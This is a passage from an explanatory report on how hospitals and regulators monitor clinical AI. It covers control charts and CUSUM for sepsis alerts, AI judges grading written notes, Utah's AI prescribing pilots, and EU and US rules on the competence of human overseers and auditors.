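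An unusual figure doesn't prove that the system has become worse. The number of alerts may rise in winter, for example, because more patients have infections. An auditor can treat the early figures as a reason to look at some charts sooner, but still needs the diagnoses to measure sensitivity.

### How a control chart works

A control chart plots a figure week by week, with a limit that chance alone should rarely cross. A common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations from the expected value. For the number of sepsis cases the alert misses each week, this gives

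limit = n × p + 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

n is the number of sepsis cases, and p is the share of them that the system usually misses. With 50 cases and a usual share of 10%, the limit is 5 + 3 × 2.12, or about 11.4, so the auditor investigates after any week with 12 or more misses.

This is stricter than the 5% convention used earlier for a single test, because a chart repeats the test every week. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each week, the auditor would get one about every 20 weeks.

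A weekly limit ignores everything that happened in earlier weeks. Three weeks with 9, 8 and 11 misses all stay below 12, although together they are strong evidence of a decline. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

new total = old total + this week's misses − 7 (or 0, if the result is negative)

The allowance of 7 misses a week is between the 5 expected at a sensitivity of 90% and the 10 expected at 80%. The total therefore keeps returning to 0 in normal weeks but tends to climb after sensitivity declines. The auditor investigates when the total reaches 6. In this invented example, the hospital installs a software update after week 4.

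| Week | Misses | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 + 8 − 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 11 | 3 + 11 − 7 | 7 (alarm) |

### False alarms and delay

An auditor can detect a decline sooner by lowering the limit, but this causes more false alarms. The next table compares three charts, assuming exactly 50 sepsis cases a week.

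| | 12 misses in a week | 10 misses in a week | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 6 years | 41 weeks | 6 years |
| Average time to detect a fall to 85% | 16 weeks | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Average time to detect a fall to 80% | 3.5 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| Average time to detect a fall to 70% | 1.2 weeks | 1 week | 1.2 weeks |

The cumulative sum detects small declines better than the limit of 12 and raises about as few false alarms. The two methods detect a sudden collapse in sensitivity equally fast. If the diagnoses arrive a month late, each detection takes a month longer.

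The limit of 10 detects a fall to 80% sooner than the limit of 12 does, by 1.7 weeks. Because the alert misses 5 more patients a week after such a fall, the earlier detection prevents about 8 misses. The lower limit also produces more false alarms, and the auditor has to investigate one a little more than once a year. Many hospitals would accept that for one chart. But if the auditor keeps 20 such charts for different systems and wards, a false alarm comes about every two weeks, and staff may stop investigating carefully.

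All these figures also depend on knowing how well the system worked at the start. If the alert's sensitivity was 88% from the start and the auditor assumed 90%, the cumulative sum raises an alarm about every 42 weeks instead of every six years, though nothing has changed. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a chart that keeps re-estimating the starting performance from past data and adjusts its limits over time. Building such a chart requires considerably more statistical knowledge than adding up misses.

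### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

The sepsis alert in the invented hospital flags patients who already have sepsis, but many other systems predict an event so that doctors can prevent it. When doctors prevent the event, a correct warning looks like a mistake. Feng and colleagues give the example of TREWS, which estimates how likely a patient under standard care is to develop septic shock, a dangerous complication of sepsis. Doctors who used it ordered antibiotics sooner, and earlier research had found that it reduced deaths and organ failure.

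This effect is easy to underestimate. For example, an alert for septic shock with the same figures as before flags 140 of 1,000 patients, including 45 of the 50 who would go into shock under standard care. If treating every flagged patient prevents 30 of those 45 cases, the records will show 15 cases of shock among the flagged patients and 5 among the others.

| | True performance | Performance in the records |
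|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 45/140 = 32% | 15/140 = 11% |
| Sensitivity | 45/50 = 90% | 15/20 = 75% |

An auditor who relied on the records might recommend switching off an alert that prevents 30 cases of shock a week, because more effective treatment makes the alert look worse in those records.

An auditor who looks only at untreated patients, whose outcomes no treatment changed, will see mostly patients with a low predicted risk. If doctors treated all 140 patients who had an alert, the only cases of shock in the untreated group would be the 5 that the alert missed, and the alert's sensitivity in that group would be 0%.

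Feng and colleagues show that an auditor can still learn from untreated patients by tracking calibration instead, checking whether those with a predicted risk of 20% continue to have the event about as often as before. The result is valid if doctors, when choosing whom to treat among patients with the same predicted risk and recorded characteristics, use nothing else that affects the outcome. Doctors usually do know something else, as the emergency physicians did with the bleeding patients, but the method can still detect a change if their choices distort the figures by the same amount throughout.

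For example, 30% of patients with a certain score might go into shock if none were treated, but only 20% of those whom doctors leave untreated, because doctors treat the sicker ones. If the rate in the untreated group rises to 30%, the rate for all patients with that score, if none were treated, has probably risen to 40%. This reasoning fails if doctors come to trust the alert more and start treating patients they would once have left untreated. A statistician cannot tell from the outcomes whether that has happened, and would have to ask the doctors or study how their treatment decisions have changed. If doctors come to treat every high-risk patient, there is no untreated group to measure.

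Feng and colleagues also tried the method on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When they left the calculator unchanged, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. An auditor monitoring a retrained version has to keep the patients used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring.

A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding a random tenth of the alerts. After ten weeks, it would have 140 flagged patients whose alerts nobody had seen, enough to estimate the positive predictive value to within about 8 percentage points. But about 45 of these patients would be heading for septic shock. Doctors would recognize some of them unaided, and the others would lose the benefit of the warning. This is hard to justify once a hospital has good evidence that the alert saves lives, so random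 withholding fits best at launch, when nobody knows whether the alert helps.

A hospital can also introduce the alert on different wards at different times, in random order, and compare how many patients die or go into shock with and without it. This measures whether patients benefit, which matters more than accuracy, but if outcomes later get worse, it doesn't show whether the software, the treatment or the staff is the cause.

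### What override rates show

Override rates are available quickly and need no chart review, but doctors can reach the same rate in very different ways. In the invented hospital, careful doctors might override 76 of the week's 95 false alarms and 5 of the 45 true alerts, or 81 of 140 alerts (58%). Exhausted doctors who dismissed alerts at random could also override 81, but about 26 of those alerts would be for patients with sepsis.

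An auditor can tell the two situations apart by having a clinician read the charts of 20 overridden alerts. About one of the patients would have had sepsis in the first situation and about six in the second.

A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. If specificity fell to 80% and the careful doctors kept their habits, the rate would rise from 58% to 67%. A rise on one ward alone could come from a local fault, or from a new group of doctors who distrust the software. The rate does not reflect missed cases, because a doctor has nothing to override when no alert appears.

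### How often users report faults

Reports from users can fill some of these gaps. They arrive within hours, and they may describe a fault that the auditor's data does not record. But an auditor cannot calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many users noticed the same fault and did not report it.

There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians report problems with AI. Indirect evidence suggests that many problems go unreported because users often don't notice them, as happened with the failing AI for heart sounds and the faulty QRISK2 scores.

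A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. If users report one fault in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten faults will produce no reports. Hospitals can make reporting more likely by putting a report button next to each alert and telling users what came of their reports. They should then expect more reports even if the system is no worse.

### From one report to a restriction

An invented case shows how a report and an audit can work together. A doctor on a surgical ward treats a patient with obvious sepsis and notices that no alert has appeared. The patient's record contains a high white cell count from that morning, but the alert system's display reads "no recent blood count". Her report identifies the patient and gives the time and the text on the display.

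The hospital's clinical safety officer reads the report that afternoon. The alert misses about five cases a week, so a single missed case would not be unusual, but a blood count that is in the record but not in the software is an anomaly. The officer asks the auditor to search for other patients with the same discrepancy. Within an hour, the auditor finds that it affects every patient on two wards, about 120 a week. Three weeks earlier, these wards began sending samples to a new laboratory machine, which labels its results with a different code.

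Nobody knows yet how many sepsis cases the alert has missed. The officer can still warn two wards immediately, because a warning requires little work and is easy to withdraw. Staff there learn that, for now, a patient without an alert may still have sepsis, and nurses start checking patients for it themselves.

Clinicians then read the charts of the 360 patients who passed through the two wards in those weeks, which takes 60 hours at ten minutes each. They find 18 patients with sepsis, 8 of whom had no alert. The auditor excludes the surgical patient who prompted the search, because including her would bias the result. That leaves 7 misses among 17 patients. At the normal miss rate of 10%, 7 or more misses would occur by chance in about one in 1,300 such searches.

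The hospital's safety committee, chaired by a senior physician, now decides what to do about the system. Switching off the alert on the two wards would be a mistake, because it still catches more than half of the sepsis cases. The danger is that staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance. On these wards, about 2.5% of the patients without an alert have sepsis, compared with 0.6% normally. The committee therefore keeps the alert running, keeps the officer's warning in place until the repair, and requires the software supplier to add the new code. The auditor later runs the repaired software on the same 360 patients, and the committee lifts the restriction once the results are back to normal. Someone also tells the doctor what she found.

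The cumulative-sum chart would probably not have raised an alarm about this fault for months. Over three weeks there were 8 misses on the two wards and about 13 in the rest of the hospital, for a total of 21, or 7 a week. That equals the chart's allowance, and at that rate an alarm takes about 12 weeks on average. But the doctor could not have known from one patient that the fault affected two whole wards.

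Roles differ between hospitals, but each hospital needs to decide in advance who can do what. In Gaube and colleagues' example of software for head CT scans, clinical safety officers watch for drift while a senior radiologist audits decisions. They also describe a compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained in response to patients' reports. Someone with authority to suspend a system should be available at night too, because a serious fault can harm patients before the next committee meeting.

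### Using AI to monitor written advice

Control charts need something to count, which is harder to find when a system writes text. Clinicians could never read every answer, so hospitals can have another language model grade each one. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) call such a model an AI judge in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. They warn that if unsafe notes are rare, an AI judge can agree with clinicians about 90% of notes and still miss every unsafe one.

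When researchers gave AI judges a pass/fail prompt to evaluate a system that advises on children's care, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated as unsafe. AI judges are also poor at detecting omissions. Across eight designs, they could hardly distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed.

A change in the judge can also look like a change in the system. In an audit of three commercial products that write medical notes, the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0% after it was given a new instruction. On a control chart, this would look like a sudden drop in the quality of the notes. To distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system, auditors can regularly have the judge score the same set of notes that clinicians have already labeled. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want clinicians to review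 a random sample of the notes that the judge did not flag, without seeing its verdict.

### Utah's pilot with Nolla Health

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which physicians gradually move from deciding to auditing. An AI from Nolla Health, a New York company, issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only among approved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physician review has three stages. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) includes the company's own description.

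| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

Accounts of the pilot differ in some details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In all accounts, physicians can prevent a wrong prescription only in the first stage, when they are users of a decision-support system. From the second stage onward, the AI decides, and physicians are auditors who can correct a prescription only after the patient has received it.

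To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Having no adverse events among a few hundred patients proves less than it seems to. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is approximately

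p = 3 / n

Zero events in 100 cases are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. If 10,000 people later used the app, 0.6% would be 60 people. For mild acne and creams, a low rate of minor errors may be acceptable. But the first-stage figure is weak evidence about the AI alone, because two physicians had the chance to stop its worst prescriptions. A list of the prescriptions they stopped at that stage, with the harm each might have caused, would be more informative.

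An AI can meet the 95% target by chance. If physicians really agree with it 92% of the time, it would still reach 95 out of 100 in 18% of trials. The target also treats all errors alike. If one applicant in twenty had a skin condition that needed a doctor's examination, and the AI prescribed acne cream to every one of them, it could still reach 95%. Nolla has reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

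Samples in the third stage can easily miss uncommon errors. The pilot's weekly volume is unknown, but if a physician checked 50 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, the chance that a week's sample contained any error would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

A physician who recognized only 70% of the errors would find one in 30% of weeks. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the physician would have to check 299 prescriptions, which would take six weeks. With a 10% sample, the first error would turn up after about 1,000 prescriptions on average, and by then about ten patients would have received a wrong one. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it depends on patients reporting them.

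An earlier Utah pilot involves more patients at each stage. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, and according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000. Zero errors in 250 cases would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%, and zero errors in 1,000 cases with a rate of up to 0.3%. A longer trial makes sense because a wrong renewal of a heart or diabetes drug can do more harm than an unsuitable acne cream.

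After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no notice of a serious safety incident from the company or the public. A practitioner was still authorizing every request at that time, so this result reflects the AI and practitioners together. The company had also graded its AI's disagreements with clinicians by risk and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Such grades are more useful than an agreement rate if someone independent checks them.

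Independence is a concern in the Nolla pilot as well. The company's chief medical advisor is on the team of physicians who oversee the AI, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The state's contract with Nolla makes the company fully responsible for monitoring (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It also lets the company share data with outside auditors the state has vetted, if patient-level records are de-identified. These auditors could use the records to check the company's agreement rate, but they might struggle to find out whether a patient later needed treatment elsewhere.

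Under draft Utah legislation of November 24, neither checking a sample nor checking after the patient has received the output would count as "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Hospitals would also have to record who is told when an AI tool fails.

Reporting a problem is of little use if nobody has agreed who can stop the system. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The physicians on the board had the clinical expertise, but the contract was with the state's AI office, and the pilot continued. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects similar disputes may follow in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, where authority over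 such tools is also unsettled.

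## What laws and standards require of users and auditors

Many rules now require people to oversee AI systems, but they specify much less about what those people must be able to do. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on "providers", the companies that develop or sell AI systems, and on "deployers", the organizations that use them, such as a hospital with a sepsis alert. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

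Besides Article 4 on AI literacy, four articles in the European Commission's consolidated text deal with competence: Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on deployers, Article 31 on notified bodies (organizations that assess products before sale), and Article 70 on national authorities.

| Article | Whose competence | What it requires | Applies to medical devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Staff who work with any AI system | Measures that support AI literacy | February 2025; weaker since July 2026 |
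| 14(4) | People who oversee a high-risk system | A system that enables them to understand, question and stop it | August 2028 |
| 26(2) | The same people | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | August 2028 |
| 31 | Notified bodies | Staff who know the relevant AI, data and legal requirements | August 2025 |
| 70 | Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale | Staff with in-depth understanding of AI, data, law and safety risks | August 2025 |

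### What the EU asks of users

Article 4 covers all AI systems, whatever their risk. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the Omnibus, the strict duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller ones in particular. A hospital must still take account of its staff's knowledge and of the patients concerned, but it can probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some staff learn little. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, advises businesses to record the measures they take.

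Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must supply these in a way that enables the people who oversee them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
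- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. It does not specify what they must be competent in. The hospital must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow them.

### What the EU asks of auditors

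A notified body must always have enough staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of "data and data computing", and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must be independent of the provider, and its assessors must not be directly involved in designing, selling or using high-risk AI. National authorities need staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks.

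Neither article mentions statistics or medicine. "Data and data computing" presumably includes some statistics, but a database engineer could fit that description without knowing how many sepsis cases a test needs. A notified body must also have the requisite competence "in the specific field". The EU's older Medical Device Regulation, from 2017, is more explicit about medical devices. It requires notified bodies to have people with clinical expertise permanently available, who can challenge a manufacturer's clinical data and recognize when they need a specialist. This only partly fits the division of labor that Laux suggested, because an individual assessor may lack medical training but the organization must have it.

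The Act sets no competence requirements for a hospital's own auditor, who runs the silent test or keeps the control chart. A notified body assesses the product before sale, so it cannot know that two wards will later connect a laboratory machine with different codes.

### How the EU rules apply to medical devices

AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for such systems by a year, to August 2, 2028. Those duties take effect earlier, on December 2, 2027, for software used in hiring or in courts. As of December 2026, therefore, only Article 4 applies among these provisions on users. The staffing requirements for notified bodies and national authorities also apply.

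Some systems will be exempt from these duties even after 2028. If a provider has already put a model of a device on the market by then, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore use an old, unchanged sepsis alert for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

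To reduce overlap with device law, the Commission can also limit parts of the Act where other laws impose equivalent requirements. It must adopt rules specifying those cases by August 2027. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer might therefore have fewer duties under the Act to make its alert easy to oversee, while the hospital would still have to find someone competent to oversee it.

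A separate reform, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could go further by making device law the main framework for AI in medical devices, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. A working group of EU governments had the plan on its agenda in May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Omnibus has already moved machinery to a list of products for which sectoral law takes over most of the Act's requirements. Machinery law must adopt the requirements of Article 14 but not those of Article 26. If medical devices followed the same model, hospitals could lose Article 26's explicit duty to choose competent overseers, unless device law added one.

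For now, devices remain under the full AI Act. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warns that its members may therefore need a new designation under the Act. The Omnibus lets qualified bodies assess AI devices in the meantime, but they must apply for designation by January 28, 2028. Their applications must list the kinds of AI they can assess, such as systems that process images, text or structured data.

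### When American law relies on the user's review

In the United States, the first legal question is whether decision-support software is a medical device at all. A 2016 law excludes software from device regulation if it meets four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
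2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The conditions are law, but the guidance is not binding. Its January 29, 2026 version explains how the FDA currently interprets them. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The law firm Katten notes that the software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown. A missing blood test is one example.

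The EU requires a competent overseer in addition to the outside assessment of a high-risk device. In the United States, software that meets all four conditions needs no FDA review as a device, partly because a professional is supposed to be able to check each recommendation herself. But that condition concerns what the developer intends, so no one has to show that doctors who use the software check its recommendations or notice when one is wrong.

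Doctors who are able to review a recommendation may not do so. British doctors could have checked any QRISK2 score by hand, yet a fault in the scores lasted for years. American law did not apply to QRISK2's use in Britain, but the FDA's guidance gives a similar example. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other conditions. The same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

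The hypothetical sepsis alert would probably be a device too. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can review a recommendation independently. Tools that mark bleeding on brain scans or suspicious areas in mammograms are devices even if a professional can review their recommendations independently, because they analyze images.

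### Disclosure rules and hospital guidance in the United States

Another federal rule, HTI-1, which the US health department published in January 2024, required makers of certified patient-record software to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, the uses to avoid, and measures of its validity and fairness. In December 2025 the department proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would abolish these "model card" requirements as part of a broad deregulation. A hospital that depends on this information should therefore secure it in the contract with its supplier.

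In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals train staff according to their roles, set up a governance structure with suitable technical expertise, assess tools for risk and bias, and monitor their quality in use. It also encourages confidential reporting of safety events. It comes closer than the FDA's conditions to treating the use and monitoring of a tool as separate jobs, since it assigns monitoring to the organization and proper use to the individual clinician. But it sets no minimum level of statistical skill for whoever does the monitoring.

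### Which rules expect users to do an auditor's work

Several of these rules could leave a doctor with tasks that she cannot do from her own cases.

| Rule | Does it expect a user to audit? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | No. It asks only for support with AI literacy |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Yes, if the only overseer is the doctor who receives the output |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Not necessarily, since a hospital can appoint several people |
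| FDA's fourth condition | Partly. She can check the inputs, but judging a validation study takes statistics |
| HTI-1 disclosures | Partly. The figures help only someone who can interpret them |
| Joint Commission guidance | No. It makes monitoring a task for the organization |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be enabled to detect "unexpected performance", which can be hard for a doctor who sees only her own cases. She can notice that an alert has used an old blood test, but she would need more than a year of her own cases to detect a moderate fall in the alert's sensitivity. An interface can shorten that time only if it shows her data from other doctors' patients.

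The Act allows a hospital to divide oversight sensibly, by making doctors responsible for interpreting and overriding individual outputs and an auditor responsible for monitoring performance. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. But a hospital could also appoint only the doctors, give them a short course and claim to have complied, and the wording of Article 26 does not clearly rule this out.

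### Standards for auditors and the UK's plans

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, requires organizations that certify AI management systems to make sure their auditors know enough about AI and about management systems to do the audits. An AI management system is the set of policies and procedures with which a company or hospital controls its AI. Auditors check it against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

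Auditing a management system is a different job from measuring an AI system's performance. The auditor might ask whether a hospital has a procedure for local validation, who is responsible for it and whether the records are complete. The hospital could pass even if its procedure required a test on only 20 sepsis cases, unless the auditor knew enough statistics to object. A certificate is therefore evidence of how well the hospital manages AI, but it doesn't show how many sepsis cases the hospital's alert misses.

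In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified a shortage of people with the right mix of skills as an obstacle to good audits. It planned to bring together a group of interested organizations to draw up a voluntary code of ethics for the profession, a framework of skills and competencies, and guidance on the information that auditors need from developers. The group could later work toward certifying or registering individual professionals. A skills framework could specify how much statistics an auditor needs to know, but one that covers banks and employers as well as hospitals would need a medical supplement.

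### The criticism that competence has no definition

Critics object that the AI Act requires competence without specifying how to recognize it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that it is unclear when oversight counts as effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an organization justifies its choices afterward. Vague rules may also lead a small company without a legal department to avoid AI altogether because it cannot tell whether it complies.

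For a doctor using the sepsis alert, "necessary competence" might mean a medical license, a one-hour course on the software, or evidence that the doctor rejects most wrong alerts and accepts most correct ones. The Lahore physicians would easily have met the first two requirements, but they scored lower when half of the cases came with wrong advice.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test compliance, one of which is a checklist. An inspector would ask whether the overseer has received adequate training, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. This is quick and resembles existing audits, but it can confirm that the conditions for oversight exist without showing that oversight works. The list could also grow without end, for example with added skills for each kind of overseer or a maximum shift length.

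The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them. Organizations could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a prediction. Langer and colleagues caution that such studies need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. A software update or a change of staff could make an old result useless.

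Testing clinicians on a single system need not take a prohibitive amount of time. Suppose the invented hospital gives each of its 50 clinicians 12 test cases, four of them with wrong advice, at five minutes a case. This takes 50 hours, plus the time to prepare the cases, compared with an average of 115 hours for each of Stanford's audits. If the clinicians reject 140 of the 200 pieces of wrong advice, the hospital can estimate the rejection rate at 70%, with an interval from about 64% to 76%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because answers from the same clinician tend to be alike. Testing ten systems once a year would take 500 hours, which a small hospital could hardly spare.

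A short test also leaves out the fatigue and interruptions of a real shift. Clinicians who miss most errors in a quiet room are unlikely to do better on a busy ward, so the test would be better at detecting poor oversight than at confirming good oversight.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, such as by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That would help in borderline cases, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. The Lahore physicians' training, for example, would have looked exemplary on paper. It may be safer to run experiments on the systems where a missed error could do the most harm, and to use checklists for the rest. Hospitals with the same software could share the cost of an experiment, provided that each checked whether its own staff and workload were similar to those in the experiment.

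Experiments are also better at testing whether overseers detect false diagnoses than whether they detect unfair treatment, because an overseer could correctly apply one definition of fairness and fail a test based on another.

### The duty to be aware of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier examine this choice in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They see a mismatch between who has the duty and who controls the causes of the bias. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider can change the display and the instructions, but the hospital controls doctors' workload, fatigue and training.

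Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a hospital's duty to choose competent overseers should include making them aware of automation bias, as far as the hospital controls its causes. They also argue that a warning from the provider is not enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they take this to mean that someone has to check whether the measures work. Their interpretation is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and a court might read it more narrowly.

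The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. In the experiment with Spanish family doctors, 56% of those who saw the AI's wrong diagnosis put it first, but so did 39% of those who did not see it. Even if the AI caused the whole difference, about 70% of the matching mistakes (39/56) would have happened anyway. A court that knew only that a doctor and an AI had made the same mistake would probably be wrong to blame the AI's influence.

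Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical form of evidence. An expert could review what the provider told users, or look for decisions made too quickly to have involved any thought. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. In that time, a clinician in the invented hospital receives about 73 alerts, about 49 of them false. If the logs also recorded her responses and she had ordered treatment within seconds of every alert, that pattern would be much stronger evidence than any single case.

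Another problem is that a provider might comply by making users too suspicious, for example by attaching a warning to every recommendation. The hospital could then be left to deal with the consequences when doctors reject good advice. The kidney specialists who failed to adopt many of GPT-5's correct diagnoses show that the harm can be large. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human errors. That preference is harder to defend in medicine, where the patient bears the consequences whether the doctor rejects good advice or accepts bad advice.

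### Why the law leaves detail to standards

The main reply to these criticisms is that a law for every sector cannot define competence in detail. The AI Act covers sepsis alerts, hiring software and border control. Requiring overseers to recognize signs of infection would be irrelevant to most of these uses, while a rule general enough for all of them would give a hospital little guidance. Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of this reasoning. They warn that measures prescribed in advance for all uses could miss important features of a particular setting, and they consider even the mention of automation bias too specific for such a broad law.

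Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the EU's AI Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to distrust it. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with new findings even if legislators did not update the Act. Standards may be easier to revise than the Act, which they thought in 2025 was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU did amend it a year later, but left the wording on automation bias unchanged.

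Leaving the detail to standards works only if the standards are published and are specific. The Omnibus gives their late preparation as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also directs the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 that could explain what competence means for different deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry may gain too much influence over standards. A reference to research would not remove that risk, and in medicine the research is still limited. The Lahore trials did not measure the effect of training, so standard-setters could not simply prescribe a course and assume that it works.

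A general law could still specify the required result. It might require overseers to show, on cases with known answers, that they catch wrong outputs without rejecting too many correct ones. It might similarly require auditors to find faults planted in a data set. The law could leave the pass marks for overseers to each sector. Hospitals and regulators would still have to agree on which errors matter most, and on how to judge questions of fairness that have no known answer.

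## How to divide training between practitioners and statistical auditors

No law or standard specifies how much training time a hospital should give its users and its auditors, and published proposals differ. In some, every clinician would learn to appraise and audit AI systems. In others, clinicians would learn to use the systems safely, and specialists would do the audits. Some proposals would also have a few clinicians train in both use and auditing to connect users with auditors.

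Research offers little help in deciding how to divide the training. For *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools*, Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues (2022) searched American studies up to 2020 and found 3,476 records. Only four measured any aspect of clinicians' competence with an AI tool, and only one of those mentioned training. Many frameworks have appeared since, but according to *AI Competency* (2026), much of the discussion has focused on listing competencies, which is only the first step toward courses, tests and pass marks.

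### Whether every clinician should learn to audit

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues for teaching everyone. It says clinicians should be able to interpret sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, understand calibration, compare vendors' claims with published tests, and audit alerts for differences between demographic groups. Its main argument is that hospitals completed the required reviews of flawed systems, such as Epic's first sepsis model, but the people who approved and used them may not have known how to judge them. The paper acknowledges that the evidence cannot show whether lack of knowledge caused these failures.

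Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, expect less of clinicians. They want clinicians to know a system's intended use, recognize unsuitable patients and implausible outputs, and record and report problems. They compare the necessary skill to using an ultrasound machine safely, and don't expect every gynecologist to become a data scientist. They assign local validation, subgroup checks and monitoring to the institution, with a named owner for each. For example, an AI committee and the quality office would be responsible for checking whether a system works equally well for different groups.

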